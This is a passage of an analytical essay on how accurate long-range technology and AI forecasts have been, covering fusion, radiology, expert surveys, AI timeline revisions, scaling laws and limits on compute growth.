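On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses a fuel pellet with lasers, delivered 2.05 megajoules of light to its target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. Its own programme had aimed to do this by 2012. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly 100 times the fusion energy released. For a power plant to break even, the target's gain (fusion energy out divided by laser energy in), the efficiency of the laser and the efficiency of the turbines must multiply to at least one. With 40% efficient turbines and the facility's current lasers, the gain would have to be about 370, compared with the 1.5 achieved. Lasers with 10%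 efficiency would reduce the required gain to 25, and the plant would also have to repeat the shot several times a second.

Reactors that use magnets have different problems, though some apply to any plant that burns deuterium and tritium. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so a plant has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. Nobody has yet done this on the necessary scale. The walls must survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and part of the reactor must carry off an extremely concentrated stream of heat. Most specialists regard these as engineering problems, but some of the materials may still require discoveries.

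Fusion schedules in early 2026 spanned more than a decade. Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to switch on SPARC in 2027 and follow it with a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion, a rival company, had a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. ITER's current plan, announced in 2024, is to begin research in 2034 and use deuterium and tritium from 2039.

Bhabha expected fusion by 1975, and how late it is depends on what he meant. If he meant a controlled release of fusion power, it came 16 years late, in 1991, when the European reactor JET released a significant amount. If he meant a useful source of energy, it is 51 years late and has still not arrived.

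### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton made two predictions, one about what machines could do and one about whether hospitals would need radiologists. The first has held up fairly well. In 2020 a team at Google reported that its program had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. Such tests can overstate a program's ability, since the images may be cleaner than those a hospital produces. Many early programs also did worse when researchers tried them on scans from a different hospital.

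A large Swedish trial provides much stronger evidence, because it took place in ordinary screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, a program first scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the highest-risk images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading the images by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 account of the full results.

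The trial compared one or two radiologists helped by a program with two who had no help. A person still looked at every image, so the trial did not test the program alone against a radiologist. Mammography is also an unusually uniform task, with a standard image and essentially one question to answer. The trial therefore shows that AI can replace much of radiologists' reading of one kind of image, which is only somewhat less than Hinton predicted.

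But Hinton's advice about training would have been harmful. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, up 48% since 2015. In May 2025, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, but he still thought he had been right about the direction.

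Mousa also cited a study in which radiologists spent just 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. If AI cut reading work everywhere by 44%, the reduction seen in the Swedish trial, it would save about 16% of a radiologist's time. A 19% rise in demand for scans would use up that saving, and cheaper, faster reading tends to increase demand. Rules about who may sign a diagnosis, and who pays when it is wrong, also slow adoption.

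We don't yet know what will happen when programs can also do most of the other 64%. For now, the radiologists' case shows that a missed prediction about jobs doesn't prove that the technology failed.

### What was missing, and where it came from

| Promise | Due | What happened | Years late | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful machine translation | 1957–1959 | Statistical service in 2006, neural in 2016 | 47 to 59 | Science, then data and computing |
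| Computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 | Mostly computing |
| Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Not yet | 41 so far | Science |
| Fifth Generation machine that converses | 1990 | 2022, by another method | 32 | Science |
| Useful fusion power | 1975 | Not yet | 51 so far | Science at first, later funding and engineering |
| AI that reads scans better than radiologists | 2021–2026 | Largely achieved for some kinds of scan | Few, if any | Reliability outside tests |
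| No need to train radiologists | 2021–2026 | Record number of training places | Still open | Adoption, and the rest of the job |

Translation, Simon's prediction for 1985 and the Fifth Generation support the missing-breakthrough argument. In each case, someone had a method that worked on a small sample and assumed it would work on everything else. The dates had no firm basis, as the argument says, and the delays were long. Radiology doesn't support the argument at all. Fusion supports it for the 1950s but is a poor example after 1976, when the dates depended on money that governments did not spend.

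The same cases also make it hard for a critic to say which idea is missing. Yngve expected progress in translation to come from understanding language, and McCarthy expected progress in chess to come from human-like patterns, but cruder methods worked in both fields. The ideas that succeeded were often old. Weaver had proposed statistics for translation in 1949, and researchers were training simple neural networks in the 1950s. These ideas looked unpromising until there was enough data and computing power to try them properly. Someone who asked in 1966 whether anyone knew how to translate by machine would have been told no, and might have missed that a usable part of the answer had already been published.

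Whether today's forecasters are repeating Dostert's mistake depends on how well the evidence extends beyond hand-picked examples. Translating his 60 sentences was almost no evidence that the system could translate others, just as a self-driving car's faultless trip along a rehearsed route is little evidence that it can handle other roads. Georgetown's researchers discovered the problem as soon as they turned to ordinary text. Current language models have faced far harsher tests, including millions of people typing in whatever they like, and they are plainly more general than anything Simon or the Japanese planners had. The old failures are therefore a weaker precedent for AI in 2026 than critics often suggest, but they remain a fair precedent for any ability that nobody has yet demonstrated outside a small experiment, such as learning on the job for years.

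## How often long-range forecasts are wrong, and in which direction

Measuring how often forecasts fail requires scoring every item on a complete list written in advance, not just a few famous cases. Researchers have done this for several lists of technology forecasts and report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### Two lists from the 1960s

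In 1963 and 1964 the research institute RAND asked experts what would happen over the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the method, called Delphi. Over four rounds, experts answered separately, saw a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and then answered again. The 82 participants, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, sat on six panels. For most items, each expert estimated the year by which the event had an even chance of happening, and the organisers reported the median.

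The science panel expected automatic language translators in the early 1970s, but useful translation of general text arrived in 2006. The automation panel expected household robots and a machine that could read an ordinary IQ test printed in English and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer included "high-IQ machines" in their picture of the year 2000, but no machine then could have understood the questions in such a test.

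Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, looked back at the study and listed 13 forecasts that were "on target" and five big misses, including fusion power and a landing on Mars. That is a 72% success rate, but he chose the items himself after what he called a cursory review. He also counted automated translation as a success, although it came more than thirty years late. His list mostly records whether things happened rather than when.

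The population panel missed in the other direction, forecasting 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 8 billion in 2100, a figure the world reached in 2022. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that the panel's numbers were well below a simple extension of past growth. Extending the early 1960s growth rate of 2% a year would have given about 6.4 billion for 2000, so the experts' judgement made the forecast worse.

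In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a bolder list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The figure was about 80% in computing and communication, and below about 50% in every other field. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

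Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) interprets this to mean that they expected 90–95% to come true, because they also published a shorter list of "less likely" innovations at roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have given the hundred "very likely" items a higher probability than that. On this reading, fewer than half of the innovations they thought almost certain happened.

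The economist John Kay (1998) described the same split between fields in *the future is not what it used to be*. He wrote that someone in 1966 who projected forward the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened. Electronics was the only area where that person would have expected too little.

### Why the scores differ so much

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most encouraging result. It covers 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army scored the forecasts from 0 to 1. A forecast earned full marks if a complete system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was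 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

Kott and Perconti also cite an earlier study in which only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study counted a forecast as a success only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a 20-year forecast had to come true in 14 to 26 years. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a technology that arrived ten years early still counted as a success. The two studies also covered different forecasts, but much of the gap is probably because it is easier to predict that something will exist by a certain date than to predict when it will first appear.

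All these lists are also poor at revealing forecasts that were too cautious. A list of things that should exist by 2000 is wrong only when a listed item fails to appear, so important developments that nobody listed don't count as errors. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the field. The lists therefore make forecasters look too optimistic, even if they missed as many developments as they wrongly predicted.

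Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, came closer to testing both kinds of error. He compared Americans' predictions from that period with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself, which fits what happened to Hinton's advice about radiologists.

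*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports a search for a study that had scored a large, varied set of forecasts of ten years or more without serious flaws. Muehlhauser found none. Many forecasts are too vague to score. The RAND experts predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and the internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Hardly any forecasters gave probabilities, so 45% correct could be a good or bad result depending on how likely they thought the events were. There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a high score may only mean that the predictions were easy. Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be careful, since most had no plan to check the results.

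### Whether AI is always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people say "twenty years" regardless of the evidence, their predictions don't help us estimate when AI will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and both agreed. Their finding that predictions cluster around 20 years ahead has held up a little better, though AI Impacts considers the evidence for it weak and sees little sign that a bias is responsible.

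The large surveys of AI researchers allow a better test because they asked the same question repeatedly. If respondents had always placed high-level machine intelligence the same number of years away, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but it hardly moved. Forecasts for narrower tasks did move later. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the first two surveys and reports that the typical date for a milestone moved three years later over those six years, half the shift expected if respondents had kept it the same number of years away.

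### Milestones that arrived early

Alexander also checked the researchers' dates for 32 specific milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. The 2016 respondents did well, with six dates too early and six too late by 2023. The 2022 respondents did badly, with nine milestones arriving before the median date they gave and none arriving late.

By 2023, nine milestones in the 2022 survey had arrived early and none late, but none could have been late yet because every median date was 2024 or later. Stronger evidence against the forecasts is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If their probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early. But ChatGPT accounted for five of the nine, so one surprise explains much of the error. Part of the error was also not in forecasting, because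 some milestones had been met before the survey. For example, a poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the experts expected this to happen in 2027.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
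| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | September 2026 at the latest |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

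The Putnam entry is based on a result from November 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best student had scored 90.

Grace and colleagues repeated all 32 questions in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT was released. Compared with 2022, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. In the same survey, the forecast for human-level performance at every task moved thirteen years earlier, which is strange because that milestone includes all the others.

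The largest miss was on the survey's question about when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 28 years before the median date respondents gave in December 2024. Few of the respondents were mathematicians, and one dramatic miss can't show the typical size of their errors. But they had published at leading AI venues, and the question was about their own field.

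The experts were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI achieved the milestones. They expected the Angry Birds milestone first, but AI still hadn't achieved it in 2023. This is a problem for critics as well as optimists, because the missing-breakthrough argument also depends on knowing which abilities are hard.

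People with forecasting experience do better, though they also find AI difficult to forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' predictions beat Laplace's rule of succession by a score of 1.25 across 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at the testing organisation METR, underestimated a trend she knew well. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a recent acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40.

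In February, Anthropic released a model with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then take only one doubling in ten months, and even the old trend was faster than that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) therefore raised her guess on 5 March to over 100 hours, which requires a doubling about every three months.

Strictly speaking, nobody had yet proved Cotra's January forecast wrong. The estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. Cotra gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the new model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the figure at the end of the year.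 If it can't, nobody will be able to score either of her forecasts properly.

Agents had also written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey had given at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Building the website looks easier than writing the compiler, so this milestone probably arrived about two years early as well.

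### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published its mistakes in unusual detail. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over all coding at a leading company and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 18.

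Some predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the method, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July, after more data had come in. A month later the group put it at 70–90%.

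Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, also revised their own forecasts. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of an "automated coder" by late 2029, well after the scenario's date, and Lifland gave even odds by early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the two had expected. By August, the dates were November 2027 and January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

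On 10 November the group issued its current forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because of a METR report. From that report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. They estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after marking it as behind schedule in February.

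The group's frequent revisions show that it is paying attention, but also that its forecasts are not very stable. Most of the 2026 revisions rest on progress in coding, so they are evidence about coding and AI research more than about work in general. The forecasters also disagreed widely in August despite sharing a model. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

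### Whose mistakes people hear about

AI Impacts identifies two selection effects that skew the forecasts available to score towards early dates. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI companies have a further reason for optimism, because investors pay for what they expect AI to do. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to repeated predictions by researchers at these companies that research would soon be automated. That weight seems about right, because the researchers see unreleased systems but their employers benefit from excitement.

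People remember failed promises better than failed doubts, so a tally that includes only promises will make pessimistic forecasts look more accurate than they are. Most people in the field know Simon's prediction that machines would do any human work, but few remember that Lighthill thought machine recognition of handwriting was out of reach. LeCun's example of the object on the table and Bouchard's claim that language models had never had a correct and novel idea were also doubts, and both failed within a year or so.

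The recent evidence has the opposite problem. Cotra and the AI Futures Project wrote about their errors because the errors surprised them, and forecasters whose dates were about right have less to write about. The Navier–Stokes result also gets attention because it was a surprise. Critics and optimists can both find mistakes that support their view, so it matters that survey researchers asked about all 32 milestones in advance, including laundry and Angry Birds.

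### What this implies for 2030–2050

Forecasters have plainly been overconfident, but that doesn't show that the survey dates are too early. Kahn and Wiener called the innovations they forecast very likely, while the AI researchers gave human-level AI only even odds of arriving by 2047. If it arrived in 2060, the researchers would not be wrong in the same way.

The exact year is very unreliable. In 2023, 2047 was 24 years away, so a 30% error either way gives a window from about 2040 to 2054. In the study that Kott and Perconti cite, only 14% of long-range forecasts came true within such a window. Errors in AI forecasts have often been far larger. The RAND experts expected automatic translation in about ten years, but it took over forty. The 2024 respondents expected the mathematical result to take thirty years, and it took less than two. Even an error of up to a factor of two would put the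 date anywhere between 2035 and 2071.

The scoring studies give some reason to trust forecasts about desk work more than those about physical work. Forecasts about information technology were more accurate in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, and the clearest recent examples of forecasts that were too cautious are in mathematics and software. For an AI that does only desk work, it is therefore reasonable to lean toward dates earlier than those in the surveys. The record does not support the same adjustment for physical work such as wiring a house, which high-level machine intelligence must also be able to do.

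A critic can also point out that many of the worst old forecasts were for things that needed a discovery, such as hibernation, general immunisation and weather control, whereas satellite broadcasting and business computers mostly needed engineering. There are exceptions, such as the Mars landing, where the obstacle was money, and none of the studies sorted its forecasts this way. But Gordon and Helmer warned that a study like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what people could extrapolate from the present. The good scores for computing forecasts therefore support a date in the 2030s or 2040s only to the extent that progress in AI comes from continuing what already works.

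## How much AI progress has come from new ideas and how much from more computing

More computing improves a language model by a fairly predictable amount, so researchers can estimate how much of the past progress it explains. The rest must have come from other sources, such as better methods or better data. If the rest is small, forecasters can predict much of future progress by extrapolating trends in chips and spending. If it is large and came from a few ideas that nobody could have planned for, premise 2 of the missing-breakthrough argument looks stronger.

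### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Across models of very different sizes, the loss closely follows a formula known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the amount of text it learns from. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the other constants by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. A larger model shrinks only the second term and more text shrinks only the third, so developers have to increase both.

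Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. If a developer divides a computing budget *C* sensibly between size and data, the formula simplifies to

L = E + K/C^γ

The exponent γ is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured value of 0.093 and cites an earlier value of 0.154 from a study that used different data. At 0.154, ten times as much computing removes 30% of the avoidable error, and the next tenfold increase removes another 21% of the original amount. Halving the avoidable error takes 90 times as much computing, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 8,100 times as much. At 0.093, halving it takes about 1,700 times as much.

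Small reductions in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects, ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A tenfold increase would therefore raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, and another would raise it to 83%. Compute has to keep multiplying for scores to keep rising at a steady pace.

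### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means needing less computing to reach the same performance. If a new method reaches an old model's score with a third of the computing, its efficiency gain is threefold. Effective compute is the amount of physical computing multiplied by this gain.

Researchers rarely observe the gain from better algorithms directly. They usually estimate how much a model's extra computing should have improved it and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that capital and labour do not explain. The remainder therefore includes the effects of better data and any errors in the estimate, as well as the effects of new ideas.

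Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain, while computing grew about ten-million-fold. Because scaling laws depend on how many times each input multiplies, the two gains should be compared in factors of ten. Algorithms contributed a little over four and computing seven, so by that measure algorithms supplied nearly 40% of the growth in effective compute.

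### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to find which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed one later improvement at a time to see how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the improvements and the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap.

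The team found the missing gains when it trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can compare any word in a passage directly with earlier ones. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a high error level, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023, the team estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer.

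Better ratios of training data to model size gave another 3.7-fold gain. In 2020 researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. In 2022 another team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. The total gain was 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio accounted for 88% of it.

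The 88% figure is shaky. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the results were extrapolated across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing, so a small error in a slope would become a huge error in the estimate. The team also did not test the effect of better data, and a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate remains. The broader finding, that a few ideas mattered far more than the rest, is easier to believe.

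This finding supports the critics' view that the decisive steps came from new ideas. But the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale and became huge only as computing budgets grew, so ideas like it can be as easy to overlook as statistical translation once was.

It also means that measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after new ideas stop. A series of ever larger transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size.

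### Newer estimates

Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the best models' performance to computing. They compared Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first part of the period they studied, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end. Training compute explained 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold, or roughly threefold a year, while the training compute of the top model rose almost 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high, because it implies that GPT-4.5 took several times more compute to train than Grok 4, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI by mid-2026. But even a few-hundredfold increase in compute would far exceed the 7.5-fold improvement in methods.

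Ideas mattered more for cheaper models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the same period.

The next important release after GPT-4.5 was GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less computing because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, against 138 for GPT-4.5. The finding that computing explains nearly everything at the frontier may therefore have become outdated within months.

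Recent estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ enormously, partly because they measure different things:

- **About 1.6-fold**, with the data and model size held fixed, in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.
- **About 3-fold**, for the computing needed to run a model of given ability, in *The Price of Progress* (2025).
- **About 10-fold**, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, as a best guess for all stages of training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.
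- **About 60-fold**, for catching up with an ability that some model already has, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Such copying reduces the computing needed to match existing abilities but doesn't improve the best model, so the 60-fold figure is a poor guide to when a missing ability will arrive. The 1.6-fold figure, by contrast, is too low because it leaves out gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

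In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the highest scores reachable with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than a single rate of progress. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still fit newer ones well. In mathematical reasoning, however, the highest score reachable with the same compute kept rising.

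### Reasoning models: a breakthrough or an engineering step?

Mathematics is also where reasoning models, the clearest recent case of a new idea, have helped most. To make one, a developer trains a pretrained model on worked solutions so that it learns to write out its steps, then uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times. Training makes the steps in the four successful attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to work for longer and to check its work, although nobody wrote rules for doing so. If the starting model is too weak to succeed even once, training has no successful attempts to reinforce, so the method became workable only after pretrained models improved.

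Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model, based on how scores rose with pretraining compute in OpenAI's other models. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and models, the gain was equivalent to around ten times as much compute, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. The extra training for reasoning probably added less than 20% to the cost. In a similar comparison of two Claude models, about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

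Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above even the faster trend. Non-reasoning models, gaining 6 points a year from GPT-4.5's score, would have reached 174 in about 2031.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning training, since developers have put their best data and most of their effort into reasoning models. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1 came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up on three of four measures, but those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth,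 which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

More computing could not have replaced a true breakthrough, but Epoch AI estimates that about ten times as much pretraining would have matched the first reasoning models' performance on those benchmarks. Both main ingredients were also familiar. Reinforcement learning already existed, and people had been asking language models to think step by step since 2022. Amodei, quoted in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, describes the change as a new focus of scaling. The best argument for calling reasoning models a breakthrough is the steeper trend, which pretraining alone might never have matched at an affordable price. On balance, they look like an unusually productive engineering step.

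Calling them a breakthrough would do little to support the critic's argument, because it would mean that a breakthrough arrived during the forecast period and that developers turned it into products within months. But forecasters also have reason for caution, since anyone who extended the ECI trend in mid-2024 would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years.

The discovery rate *h* is hard to estimate from this history. Counting the transformer, the Chinchilla ratio and reasoning models as major ideas gives three between 2012 and 2024, or 0.25 a year, five times the illustrative rate of 0.05. But people chose these three afterwards because they had worked, and none of them solved catastrophic forgetting.

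### How far the inputs can grow

AI progress can keep relying on growth in computing only as long as developers can afford that growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected what would happen if training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year. Training the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the computing used for the largest in 2025. A cluster able to train one would cost around $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power, approaching the average demand of a large city. If human text ran short, developers would need more images, video and model-generated data. Epoch's researchers saw no single compelling reason why the trend must stop before 2030.

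Chips are a tighter limit over a longer period. The study projected that the world's stock of leading AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year, about half the growth factor of the largest training runs. The runs could grow faster than the stock because each used only about 2.5% of it. At those rates, a single run would need the entire stock after five or six years.

More recent figures are similar. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

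Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. OpenAI and Anthropic had only about 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so they can still grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Once they have most of it, increasing their computing fourfold a year would require total spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Growth in computing is therefore likely to slow within a few years unless AI speeds up the whole economy. Progress could still continue, because even flat spending would add chips for years.

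### Ord's calculation

Reinforcement learning may reach its limit first. Toby Ord's calculation about the world's electricity, which Bouchard cited, comes from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). Ord started with two graphs OpenAI published for o1. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training.

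Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that matching such a jump by having the model think longer takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, so matching the jump that way would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

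Developers made the first million-fold increase in computing for reinforcement learning cheaply because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Another million-fold increase would mean building a million new data centres, five for each of the 200,000 processors that trained Grok 4, and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

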